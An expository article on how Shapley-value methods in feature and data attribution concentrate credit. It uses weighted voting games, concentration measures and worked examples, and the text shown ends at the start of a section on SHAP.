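# Concentration of credit in Shapley-based feature and training-data attribution

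## The Shapley value and what concentrated credit means

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a jointly produced result among its contributors. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 in the field of cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by acting together. In machine learning, SHAP uses the rule to divide the difference between a single model prediction and a baseline prediction among the model's input features. Data Shapley uses it to divide a trained model's performance among the training examples, or among the owners who supplied them.

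The result is one number for each feature, example or owner, and these numbers can be very uneven. Three features out of forty may receive most of the credit for a lending decision, or one hospital out of twenty may earn half of the payment for a shared dataset. Whether the other features or hospitals matter much depends on how the rule works and on how much of the unevenness comes from the choices of whoever set up the calculation.

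### Contributors, coalitions and marginal contributions

A contributor, called a "player" in game theory, is anything that receives credit, such as a feature, a training example, a data owner or a voter. A coalition is any subset of the contributors, including the empty set and the set $N$ of all $n$ contributors. The value function $v$, usually called the utility in data valuation, assigns a number to every coalition. For example, this number can be the prediction a model makes using only the features in the coalition, or the test accuracy it reaches after training only on the examples in the coalition.

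*Feature Attribution* (Acharya and de Raaij, 2026), lecture notes from a Harvard course on economics and computation, starts from the textbook case, in which $v$ is never negative and the empty coalition is worth 0. Neither condition has to hold in machine learning. A model has a baseline prediction even without any features, so feature attribution divides $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$ among the features. A mislabelled training example can lower accuracy, so credits can be negative.

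When contributor $i$ joins coalition $S$, the value changes by $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$, and as a rule it depends on who is in $S$ already: a second thermometer adds little to a weather forecast that uses the first. A fair division therefore cannot rest on one coalition picked at will. Shapley's solution is to let the contributors join one at a time, in every possible order, and to average what each of them adds on arrival:

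$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ join orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the coalition of those who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives the equivalent sum over coalitions. For the coalition $S$ that $i$ joins, it reads:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

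The fraction is the share of all $n!$ arrival orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Those members can arrive in $|S|!$ orders, and the contributors after $i$ can arrive in $(n-|S|-1)!$. The fractions for all coalitions of any given size sum to $1/n$, so a contributor joins an empty coalition as often as one containing all the others.

### A game with three contributors

Acharya and de Raaij give an example of a vote among three contributors. A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a coalition wins if it has at least 2.5 votes. The value function is 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for any other. In each order in which the contributors can join, exactly one of them turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and that contributor receives the 1.

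| Join order | Votes after each arrival | Who collects the 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2, 3, 4 | B |
| A, C, B | 2, 3, 4 | C |
| B, A, C | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| B, C, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |
| C, A, B | 1, 3, 4 | A |
| C, B, A | 1, 2, 4 | A |

A receives the credit in four of the six orders, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. The sum over coalitions gives the same value for A. A adds 0 to the empty coalition and 1 to each of {B}, {C} and {B, C}, whose fractions are 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, for a total of 2/3.

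A holds half of the votes and gets two thirds of the credit. If the quota rises to 4, so that all three must agree, each gets 1/3, even though their votes haven't changed. Another example in the lecture notes has three parties with three, two and one seats and a quota of 4. The same count gives them 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the credit. The middle party has twice as many seats as the smallest but gets no more credit, because each can only help the largest party reach the quota.

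### What the axioms fix

The case for this average rests on a set of axioms. According to Sobolev, Shapley's three axioms were efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Shapley stated efficiency for any coalition that contains every player who makes a difference, which also implies that players who make no difference get nothing. Modern accounts usually state this implication separately as the null player axiom, and refer to additivity where Sobolev refers to linearity.

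Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the value of the full coalition, but leaves open who gets the credit. Symmetry requires equal credit for two contributors who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. It doesn't determine how far apart their credits should be if they differ for any such coalition. The null player axiom gives 0 to a contributor who never changes the value of any coalition, but doesn't determine what to give one who makes a difference to only one coalition in a million. Additivity requires the credits for the sum of two value functions over the same contributors to equal the sums of the credits for each function. For example, if the value is the number of correct answers on a test, each contributor's credit for the whole test must equal the sum of their credits for its two halves. Additivity leaves open how to divide the credit for either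 half.

The average above is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms for a given value function. But the axioms allow any degree of inequality in the credits, from none to total. To see this, suppose each contributor is assigned an arbitrary number, and the value of a coalition is the sum of its members' numbers. Each contributor's marginal contribution is then always its own number, and so is its Shapley value.

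A larger example shows how much the division of credit depends on the value function. Of 71 contributors, one has 30 units and the other seventy have 1 unit each, for a total of 100 units.

If a coalition's value is the number of units in it, the large contributor gets 30 and each of the seventy small ones gets 1. Suppose instead that a coalition is worth its units only if it includes the large contributor, and otherwise nothing. A small contributor then adds its unit only when it arrives after the large one, which happens in half of the orders, so its credit is 0.5. The small contributors get 35 in total, and the large one gets the remaining 65 because efficiency requires the credits to sum to 100. If the 100 units count only when all 71 contributors are present, all are equally necessary and each gets about 1.4. With the same contributors, sizes and axioms, the largest share therefore ranges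 from about 1.4% to 65%, depending on how coalitions are valued.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that the choice of value function substantially affects feature attributions.

Acharya and de Raaij consider symmetry and the null player axiom easy to defend, but additivity harder, because a reasonable division need not satisfy it. They also defend the Shapley value on grounds of stability. A division is in the core of a game if no coalition gets less than it could obtain by itself. The Shapley value is always in the core in games where a contributor's marginal contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows.

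Voting games do not meet that condition. In the three-voter game, A and B can win without C and so obtain 1, but their Shapley values add up to 5/6. The same is true of A and C. The only division in the core gives everything to A, so a reader who cares about stability would want the credit in this game to be more concentrated than Shapley's rule makes it. This argument has some force for data owners, because they can take their data elsewhere, but hardly any for a model's features.

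### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few contributors hold most of the credit. All the usual measures start from credit shares, which are each contributor's value divided by the total. For example, credits of 6, 2, 1 and 1 give shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

The top-k share is the sum of the k largest shares. Here the top-1 share is 60% and the top-2 share is 80%. This measure is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the remaining credit is spread, and someone has to choose k.

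The Gini index, familiar from income statistics, compares every contributor with every other:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n\sum_i x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the credit of contributor $i$. For non-negative credits it is 0 when all are equal and reaches at most $1 - 1/n$, when one contributor has everything. The six pairs in the list differ by 4, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 0, which makes 16. The double sum counts each pair twice, so $G = 32/80 = 0.4$.

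The effective number of contributors is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. It equals n when n contributors share the credit equally. Here the squared shares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01, which sum to 0.42, so the credit is about as concentrated as if 2.4 contributors shared it equally.

Some researchers use the name for a different formula. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) applies SHAP ten times per second to a model of how risky a driving situation feels, and tracks how many cues contribute at each moment. Its effective number is $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the shares, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. This version also gives n for n equal shares, but it gives small shares more weight, and its value for the list above is almost 3.0. Effective numbers from two publications are comparable only if both use the same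 formula.

These measures assume that all credits have the same sign. A second list, 6, −6, 5 and 5, also adds up to 10, and its largest share is again 60%. But its squared shares sum to 1.22, which gives an effective number of 0.8, fewer than one contributor. Its Gini index is 0.9, although the maximum for four non-negative credits is 0.75. This happens because positive and negative credits cancel in the total, so dividing by it makes each share too large.

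The common remedy is to take absolute values first and divide by their sum, which is 22 here. The effective number then becomes 4.0 and the Gini index 0.05, so a list that looked extremely concentrated now looks almost equal. But the 6 and the −6 hold 55% of the absolute credit, even though removing both would leave the total at 10 if the contributions add up. Absolute shares measure how much each contributor moves the result in either direction, not who is responsible for the net outcome, so a reader needs the signed values as well.

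| Credits | Largest share | Gini index | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 60% | 0.40 | 2.4 |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 and four zeros | 60% | 0.70 | 2.4 |
| 6, −6, 5, 5, with signs | 60% | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| 6, −6, 5, 5, absolute values | 27% | 0.05 | 4.0 |
| 71 contributors, units add up | 30% | 0.29 | 10.3 |
| 71 contributors, nothing without the large one | 65% | 0.64 | 2.4 |

The measures can also disagree when no credit is negative. Adding four contributors with zero credit to the list 6, 2, 1, 1 raises its Gini index from 0.40 to 0.70 but doesn't change the largest share or the effective number. The 71 contributors whose units add up have a lower Gini index than the original list, even though one of them has thirty times as much credit as any other. This is because the index compares contributors in pairs, and most of the pairs are drawn from the seventy small contributors, who all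 have equal credit.

The effect of zeros matters in practice. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured the Gini index of absolute attributions, including those of DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks. Most pixels in images of handwritten digits are black, and even an ordinary model can score high on the index. They therefore compared training methods mainly by how much the index changed relative to an ordinarily trained model. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs altered to increase its error, raised the average index for DeepSHAP by 0.06 on the digits and 0.08 on pictures of clothing, but lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 4.7% respectively. A standard penalty on large model weights raised the index by less than 0.01 on either set of images. These shifts are modest, but the images were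 the same throughout, so the concentration of credit can depend on how the model was trained and not only on the data.

### Three kinds of unequal weight

"Unequal weights" among contributors may mean any of three things. In the three-voter game, where A's credit is 2/3, each can be changed separately.

A priority weight is a number set from outside the game that makes a contributor tend to join earlier or later in the averaged orders. In the extreme case where A always joins last, A's credit rises to 1 because B and C never reach the quota without A. If A always joins first, its credit is 0 and B and C get half each. The credit changes even though the votes and the quota stay the same. Priority weights preserve efficiency but can break symmetry. If B must always come before C, B gets 1/3 and C gets nothing, although they have one vote each.

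A coalition-size weight is the importance a method gives to marginal contributions to small or large coalitions. If each of the four coalitions that A might join counts equally, instead of by Shapley's fractions, and the same is done for B and C, then A gets 3/4 and B and C get 1/4 each. Symmetry still holds, but the credits add up to 5/4. This can happen with semivalues, a family of rules that gives up efficiency. With many contributors, counting coalitions equally changes the weights drastically because almost all coalitions contain about half of the contributors, as Acharya and de Raaij point out. For one contributor out of 71, about 96% of the coalitions it could join have between 27 and 43 members, whereas Shapley's rule gives those sizes 24% of the weight.

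Where contributions simply add up, neither device has any effect on the shares, since a contributor adds the same amount to every coalition.

Weight in the game is a contributor's size inside the value function, such as its number of votes, its coefficient in a model or its number of data points. Changing a contributor's weight changes the game, but its credit need not change in proportion. If A has one vote, like B and C, it gets 1/3 of the credit. With two votes it gets 2/3. With three it wins alone and gets all the credit, so more votes add nothing.

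## When large voters get more or less credit than their weight (1954 to 2018)

In 1954, a year after publishing his value, Shapley applied it to voting together with the economist Martin Shubik. They wanted to measure how much influence each member of a committee has on its decisions. The setting was a weighted voting game, like the three-voter game above. Each voter $i$ has a weight $w_i$, such as a number of seats or shares, and a coalition wins if its weights add up to at least the quota $q$:

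$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sum_{i \in S} w_i \ge q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In each join order, the voter who turns a losing coalition into a winning one is pivotal. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all join orders in which that voter is pivotal, so it is the Shapley value of this game. One can compare the index directly with the voter's share of the total weight.

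Some predictive models are also weighted voting games. For example, a lender might give points for income, savings and years in a job, and approve every applicant who reaches a cutoff. The features are then the voters, provided that the credit is for the approval and not for the number of points. In *Neural Payoff Machines*, Cornelisse, Rood and colleagues (2022) train neural networks to predict Shapley values for both voting games and feature attribution.

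### Equal credit for unequal weights

Suppose three voters have weights of 49, 49 and 2, and the quota is 51. No voter can win alone, but any two can, because even 49 and 2 add up to 51. The second voter to join is therefore always pivotal. Each voter comes second in a third of the join orders, so each gets 1/3 of the credit. A quota of 50 gives the same result.

If the quota is 52, a large voter and the small one together fall short of it. Both large voters have to agree, so the small one never makes a difference, and the credits are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. They stay that way up to a quota of 98. At 99 or 100, all three voters have to agree, and each gets 1/3 again. The small voter has 2% of the weight, but its credit is either 0 or 1/3 at every quota.

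Kurz (2018), in *Approximating Power by Weights*, gives the example of a company whose three major shareholders own 35%, 34% and 17%, while many private shareholders own the other 14%. Decisions need a simple majority. Any two major shareholders can form one, but the largest shareholder and all the private shareholders together have only 49%. The three major shareholders therefore get 1/3 of the credit each, and the private shareholders get none.

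Kurz measures the gap between credit and weight by adding up the absolute differences:

$$D = \sum_{i} |\phi_i - w_i|$$

Here $w_i$ is the voter's share of the total weight. $D$ is 0 if every voter's credit equals its weight, and it cannot exceed 2. Half of $D$ is the amount of credit that would have to move between voters to make each voter's credit equal its weight. For the company, $D$ is about 0.33, so roughly 16% of the credit would have to move, all of it away from the 17% shareholder.

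### One large voter among very many small ones

With three or four voters, each voter's credit depends on which of a few sums of weights reach the quota. The relation between weight and credit is more regular when most of the voters are small. Shapley and the mathematician John Milnor studied the extreme case, which they called an oceanic game, where a few large voters face an "ocean" of voters who are individually negligible but have substantial weight as a group.

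Let one large voter have weight $w$ and the ocean $1-w$, so that the total is 1. Give every voter a random arrival time between 0 and 1. Sorting the voters by arrival time makes all join orders equally likely. Because the ocean is so large, almost exactly a fraction $t$ of it has arrived by time $t$, with a weight of $t(1-w)$. If the large voter arrives at time $t$, it is pivotal when the ocean alone is still short of the quota but the two together reach it:

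$$t(1-w) < q \le t(1-w) + w$$

Solving for $t$ gives the window of arrival times in which the large voter is pivotal:

$$\frac{q-w}{1-w} \le t < \frac{q}{1-w}$$

The window has length $w/(1-w)$. If the quota lies between $w$ and $1-w$, the whole window fits between 0 and 1, and the chance of arriving in it equals its length. The large voter's credit is then

$$\phi = \frac{w}{1-w}$$

This is always more than $w$, and the excess grows quickly as $w$ rises. A voter with 10% of the weight gets 11% of the credit, one with 30% gets 43%, and one with 40% gets 67%. Within this range the exact quota makes no difference.

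Outside the range, part of the window falls before time 0 or after time 1 and is lost. With a quota below both $w$ and $1-w$ the credit is $q/(1-w)$, and with a quota above both it is $(1-q)/(1-w)$. One formula covers every case, including that of a voter with more than half of the weight:

$$\phi = \frac{\min(w,\ 1-w,\ q,\ 1-q)}{1-w}$$

The large voter's credit falls towards zero as the quota approaches 0% or 100% of the total weight. If the quota is very low, a few small voters usually reach it before the large one arrives. If it is very high, the large voter has usually arrived before the last small voters bring the total up to the quota. A voter with 30% of the weight gets less than 30% of the credit when the quota is below 21% or above 79%.

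When the quota is high, a voter can also have a veto but get little credit. At a quota of 90%, nothing can pass without the 30% voter, since the others have only 70%. But its credit is only 14%, because almost all of the small voters have to agree as well.

### Two large voters of equal size

A second large voter can reverse the result. Suppose two voters have weight 0.4 each, the ocean has 0.2, and the quota is 0.5. One large voter and half of the ocean exactly meet the quota, so who gets the credit depends on which large voters have arrived by time 0.5, when half of the ocean is present.

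With probability 1/2, exactly one of the large voters has arrived by the time half of the ocean has, and the ocean voter who arrives at that moment is pivotal. With probability 1/4, both have arrived, and the second was pivotal because the first had less than half of the ocean with it. With probability 1/4, neither has arrived, and the first to arrive afterwards is pivotal. The ocean therefore gets 0.5, and each large voter gets 0.25.

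Each large voter thus gets 25% of the credit with 40% of the weight. The ocean gets half of the credit with 20% of the weight, because the two large voters often leave each other just short of a majority. If one large voter's 40% belonged to the ocean instead, the other would get 67% of the credit.

For any quota $q$ between 0.4 and 0.6, one large voter needs a fraction $\tau = (q-0.4)/0.2$ of the ocean to win. By the same argument, the ocean's credit is the probability that exactly one large voter has arrived by time $\tau$, which is $2\tau(1-\tau)$. This credit is highest at $q = 0.5$ and zero at 0.4 and 0.6. The large voters get less than their weight at quotas between about 0.42 and 0.58. They also get less at quotas below about 0.11 or above about 0.89, for the same reasons as a single large voter. Under a two-thirds majority rule, one large voter and the entire ocean together fall short,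 so the two large voters get 0.5 each and the ocean gets nothing.

The effective number of contributors is about 3.1 when measured by weight. When measured by credit, it is 8 at a quota of one half and 2 at a quota of two thirds, so in this example the quota alone determines whether the game spreads or concentrates the credit.

### The 71 contributors with a quota

In the example of 71 contributors, one has 30 units and the other seventy have 1 unit each. Now suppose a coalition is worth 1 if it has at least 51 of the 100 units, and 0 otherwise. The large contributor is equally likely to join in any of the 71 positions. It is pivotal if between 21 and 50 small contributors have joined before it, because with fewer than 21 the coalition would still be short of 51 units, and with more than 50 it would already have them. This happens in 30 of the 71 positions, so the large contributor's credit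 is 30/71, or about 42%. The formula for the ocean gives 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, so seventy small contributors give nearly the same result as infinitely many.

The small contributors share the other 41/71 and get about 0.8% each. The large one has 30 times the weight of a small one but 51 times the credit. The effective number of contributors falls from 10.3 by weight to 5.5 by credit.

| Quota | Credit of the large contributor | Credit of the seventy small ones | Effective number |
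|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 100 | 1.4% | 98.6% | 71.0 |
| 10 or 91 | 14.1% | 85.9% | 32.9 |
| 21 or 80 | 29.6% | 70.4% | 10.6 |
| 30 to 71 | 42.3% | 57.7% | 5.5 |
| Weight, for comparison | 30.0% | 70.0% | 10.3 |

Each low quota gives every contributor the same credit as a matching high quota. For example, whoever is pivotal for a quota of 10 is also pivotal for a quota of 91 when everyone joins in the reverse order. The large contributor gets more credit than its weight at quotas from 22 to 79, and less at all others. A two-thirds majority gives it no more credit than a simple majority.

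All of this assumes a fixed list of contributors. If one of them splits up or merges with another, the game changes, and so does the credit.

The effect is strongest when the large contributor needs little or no help from the others to reach the quota. Suppose it now has 70 units, half of a new total of 140, and the quota is 70. It wins alone, and a small contributor is pivotal only if it joins after the other 69 small ones and before the large one. The large contributor gets 70/71 of the credit, or 98.6%, for half of the weight. In Kurz's general version, one of $n$ voters has half of the weight and gets $(n-1)/n$ of the credit.

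### When credit approaches weight

In many games the two are nevertheless close. The game theorist Abraham Neyman proved in 1982 that this must happen under two conditions, and Kurz restates the theorem. Let $\Delta$ be the largest voter's share of the weight. For every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ there are positive constants $\delta$ and $K$ such that

$$\Delta < \delta \quad\text{and}\quad K\Delta < q < 1 - K\Delta \quad\text{imply}\quad \sum_i |\phi_i - w_i| < \varepsilon$$

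In words, credit approaches weight if every single voter becomes negligible and the quota stays many times the largest weight away from both ends.

Both conditions are necessary. If the large voter keeps its 30% while the other 70% is cut into ever smaller pieces, its credit approaches 43%, not 30%. Adding voters does not help as long as one of them stays large. The quota matters even when there are no large voters. Suppose half the voters have weight 2, the other half have weight 1, and all of them must agree. Then everyone gets the same credit, so the heavier half has two thirds of the weight but only half of the credit, no matter how many voters there are.

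The first condition can also be stated using the effective number of voters by weight, a measure political scientists use to count parties. Kurz shows that this number always lies between $1/\Delta$ and $1/\Delta^2$, so it grows without limit exactly when the largest share shrinks to zero. In a single game, though, an effective number of ten doesn't guarantee that all voters are small. With a largest share of 30%, the effective number can be anything from about 3.6 to just over 11. The 71 contributors are near the top of that range because the rest of the weight is so evenly spread.

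Neyman's theorem doesn't say how small is small enough. The constants are buried in the proof, which was meant for games with infinitely many players. Kurz looks for explicit limits of the form

$$D \le \frac{c\,\Delta}{\min(q,\ 1-q)}$$

He proves such limits for several other measures of voting power, with $c$ equal to 2 or 4, but leaves the question open for the Shapley–Shubik index. After calculations covering all weighted games with up to nine voters (993,061,482 of them with exactly nine), he conjectures which games are the worst cases. If the conjecture is correct, the limit holds for this index with $c = 5$.

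Even then, the bound would be useful only for games without large voters. At a quota of one half, it would guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 only if no voter had more than 1% of the weight. For the 71 contributors with a quota of 51, the actual gap is 0.25, but the bound would be about 3, even though no gap can exceed 2.

Kurz shows that no power index is guaranteed to stay close to the weights if one controls only the quota or only the largest weight, so a better constant would not solve the problem. For every quota, and for every largest weight, some game has a gap of at least 1/3 between the index and the weights. This happens because different sets of weights can describe the same game. A power index depends only on which coalitions win, so it gives the same values for all of these sets. If two sets are far apart, those values cannot be close to both.

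The United Nations Security Council is a real case of this, if one ignores abstentions. A resolution needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others. One can describe this rule by giving each permanent member 7 votes and each other member 1 vote, with a quota of 39 out of 45. A permanent member then has 15.6% of the votes. One can also give each permanent member 100 votes and set the quota at 504 out of 510, which raises its share to 19.6%. The same coalitions win in both cases, so a permanent member's Shapley–Shubik index is 19.6% either way. That is clearly more than its share of the votes under the first set of weights and almost exactly its share under the second.

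Comparing credit with weight is informative only if the weights measure something independently, such as shares owned or records supplied. If someone chose the weights only to describe which coalitions win, any excess of credit over weight is partly due to that choice.

Kurz extends this argument and finds that the ratio $\Delta/\min(q,1-q)$ is unavoidable, up to a constant factor. The worst-case gap does not shrink unless $\Delta$ does. He concludes that limits of this form are of no practical use for an ocean with large voters. He suggests calculating the few large voters individually and treating only the small ones as a mass, as the formula $w/(1-w)$ does.

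The total gap can be small even when a small voter's credit is far out of proportion to its weight. Kurz's example has one voter of weight 1 among many of weight 2. With seventy of the heavier voters, the total weight is 141. If the quota is 71, any 36 voters win, so the light voter gets 1/71 of the credit like everyone else, about twice its share of the weight. If the quota is 72, winning takes 36 heavy voters, so the light voter gets nothing. The total gap is below 0.02 in both games.

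### Weights drawn at random

These proofs use specially constructed worst cases. Another approach is to draw the weights at random and study the average result. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) reports that voting power is highly erratic as the quota changes when the weights are fixed, and that averaging over random weights smooths this out.

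Filmus, Oren and Soundararajan (2016), in *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights*, draw $n$ weights independently from the same distribution and calculate the expected credit of the largest and the smallest voter. Suppose the largest weight is $x$. The others join one at a time, and the running total rises in random steps. The largest voter is pivotal if it joins when the running total is below the quota by no more than $x$. The question is therefore how many of the running totals fall into this stretch of length $x$. By a result from renewal theory, the study of sums of random steps, the expected number is close to $x$ divided by the average step. Since the largest voter is equally likely to join in each of the $n$ positions, its expected credit is

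$$\mathbb{E}[\phi_{\max}] \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{x}{\mathbb{E}[X \mid X \le x]}\right]$$

The inner average is the mean weight of a voter known to weigh no more than $x$. The same reasoning gives 30/71 for the 71 contributors, with $x = 30$, steps of 1 and 71 positions. The formula for the smallest voter is the same, except that $x is$ the smallest weight and the other voters weigh at least $x$.

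If the weights are uniform between 0 and 1 and the largest is $x$, the others average $x/2$. The largest weight is then twice that average whatever the value of $x$, and the largest voter's expected share of the credit is $2/n$. The smallest voter's is about $2/n^2$. With 71 voters, these shares are 2.8% and 0.04%. If the weights follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, the expected shares are about $(\ln n + 0.577)/n$ for the largest voter and about $1/n^2$ for the smallest, or roughly 7% and 0.02% with 71 voters.

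These credits are very unequal, but so are the weights. Boratyn and colleagues study weights that divide the total uniformly at random, which is the same as drawing exponential weights and dividing them by their sum. The $k$-th largest voter then has an expected share of

$$\mathbb{E}[w_{(k)}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=k}^{n}\frac{1}{j}$$

The largest of 71 voters also gets about 7% of the credit on average, hardly any more than its weight. Boratyn and colleagues report a related 2014 result by Jelnov and Tauman that, for weights of this kind, the expected ratio of the Shapley–Shubik index to the weight approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. This agrees with Neyman's theorem, because the largest share shrinks as more voters join.

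Games with one very large voter are rare under such assumptions. Boratyn and colleagues calculate that the squared weights add up to $2/(n+1)$ on average. For 71 voters, this corresponds to an effective number of about 36, compared with 10.3 in the 71-contributor example. The chance that any of the 71 voters would have 30% or more of the weight is about one in a billion. The finding that credit follows weight in random games is therefore no reason to expect the same in a game with a dominant contributor.

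The formula of Filmus and colleagues also requires the density of the weights to fall at least as fast as an exponential curve and to be smooth apart from a limited number of breaks. The quota must stay away from both ends of its range. They prove the result only for the largest and smallest voters, and only when the quota is a fixed number rather than a percentage of the weights drawn. They conjecture that the same formulas hold for percentage quotas, and that a voter of middling rank gets credit in proportion to its weight. Simulations of a million games per setting agree with this. The simulations covering every rank had up to 100 voters.

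The condition on the density excludes heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto distribution, which economists use for incomes and firm sizes. If the tail is heavy enough, the largest draw remains a substantial share of the total no matter how many draws there are. In that case, the formula for the ocean is a better guide than the averages for uniform or exponential weights.

### Nearly equal weights

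Random weights can also be almost equal and still produce unequal credit, depending on the quota. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (Oren, Filmus and colleagues, 2014) studies a model in which each of $m$ people votes for one of $n$ parties at random, and a party's weight is its number of votes. With 30 parties and 10,000 votes, each party has a weight of about 333. As the quota rises, the gap between the credits of the strongest and weakest parties widens and narrows in cycles of about 333 votes.

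Halfway between two multiples of the average party size, only the number of parties in a coalition matters. If the quota is three and a half times the average, any four parties win and no three do. All parties then have exactly $1/n$ of the credit, although their weights differ slightly. Oren and colleagues prove that this happens with probability at least $1 - 2(2/n)^n$, provided the quota is more than

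$$\frac{m}{n}\sqrt{\frac{3n^3}{m}}$$

votes away from every multiple of $m/n$. No quota can meet this requirement unless there are more than $12n^3$ votes. For 30 parties that means 324,000, so the proof covers much larger elections than the one with 10,000 votes, where the pattern is already visible.

When the quota is a small multiple of the average party's votes, such as exactly three times, even slight differences between parties matter. Three parties then win only if their combined votes reach the expected total, and a coalition of three that includes the weakest party nearly always falls short. The weakest party's expected credit is therefore only about $1/(2n)$, half of an equal share. At quotas in the middle of the range, it loses very little credit, because a coalition near the quota contains a large fraction of all parties, and the random variation in their combined votes is much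 greater than the weakest party's shortfall.

Credit can thus be more equal than weight or much less equal, even when there are no large voters. When contributors are almost the same size, a twofold difference in credit may reflect only chance and the particular quota.

### Weights that exceed all smaller ones combined

Super-increasing weights are at the opposite extreme. Each weight is greater than the sum of all smaller ones, as in 8, 4, 2 and 1. In the same election model, Oren and colleagues obtain such weights when each party is less than half as popular as the next larger one. The number of votes needed grows exponentially with the number of parties.

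For these games they derive the credits exactly. Number the voters from the largest to the smallest. For any quota there is one lightest winning coalition, $A$; let $a_0 < a_1 < \dots < a_r$ be the numbers of its members. A voter $i$ outside this coalition gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{t:\,a_t > i} \frac{1}{a_t\binom{a_t - 1}{t}}$$

and a member $i = a_s$ gets

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{a_s\binom{a_s - 1}{s}} - \sum_{t:\,a_t > i} \frac{1}{a_t\binom{a_t - 1}{t-1}}$$

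With weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 and a quota of 10, the lightest winning coalition is voters 1 and 3, who have weights 8 and 2. The largest voter gets $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$. The voter with weight 4 is not in the coalition and gets $1/(3 \times 2) = 1/6$. The voter with weight 2 also gets 1/6, and the smallest gets nothing.

| Quota | Weight 8 | Weight 4 | Weight 2 | Weight 1 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
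| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 11 | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 13 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4.0 |
| Share of weight | 53% | 27% | 13% | 7% | 2.6 |

The largest voter has 53% of the weight, but its credit ranges from 25% to 100% depending on the quota. The smaller voters' credit also changes irregularly with the quota. The voter with weight 2 gets no credit at a quota of 12 but a third of the total at 14, as much as the voter with four times its weight.

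Many of the credits in the table are equal. Oren and colleagues prove that two voters next to each other in weight get the same credit if both or neither belong to the lightest winning coalition. They also claim, incorrectly, that every voter except the largest and the smallest must tie with a neighbour. At a quota of 11, the voter with weight 4 gets 1/4, while its neighbours get 7/12 and 1/12.

The credits depend only on which winning coalition is lightest, not on how steeply the weights rise. With weights of 1000, 100, 10 and 1, the largest voter has 90% of the total. The possible divisions of credit are the same as before, but how often each occurs changes. The largest voter gets all the credit at every quota from 112 to 1000, whereas with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 it gets all the credit only at a quota of 8. At a quota of 1111 everyone has to agree, so the largest voter gets a quarter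 of the credit, the same as the voter with a single vote.

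## How SHAP divides a prediction among features (from 2017)

In a voting game, the votes and the quota determine the value of every coalition. Most predictive models, however, need a value for every feature, so a model that uses income, savings and age cannot make a prediction from income alone. To apply the Shapley value, someone has to decide what the model receives in place of the missing savings and age. This decision can change the credits as much as the quota does in a voting game.

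SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which the computer scientists Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already divided predictions by Shapley values in 2010. Lundberg and Lee showed that several explanation methods of the time had the same form. Each describes a single prediction as a sum:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i z_i$$

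Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\phi_0$ is the prediction without any features, and $\phi_i$ is the credit of feature $i$. Lundberg and Lee set three requirements. The sum must equal the model's prediction when all features are present, which is the same as efficiency. A missing feature must get no credit. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's credit must not fall. For a given value function, only the Shapley values meet all three requirements.

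The 2017 SHAP paper defines the value of a coalition $S$ as the prediction one would expect on average knowing only the features in $S$. This is hard to calculate, so the paper mostly computes a simpler version that assumes the features are independent of each other. The two versions agree when the features really are independent.

Exact calculation is also expensive, because 71 features have more than $10^{21}$ coalitions. Lundberg and Lee's general method, Kernel SHAP, evaluates a sample of coalitions and fits the sum $g$ to the results by weighted regression. A coalition $S$ gets the weight

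$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

With these weights, a regression on all coalitions would give exactly the Shapley values. Other variants use the structure of a particular type of model. TreeExplainer works on ensembles of decision trees, and DeepSHAP on neural networks.

### Three ways to treat an absent feature

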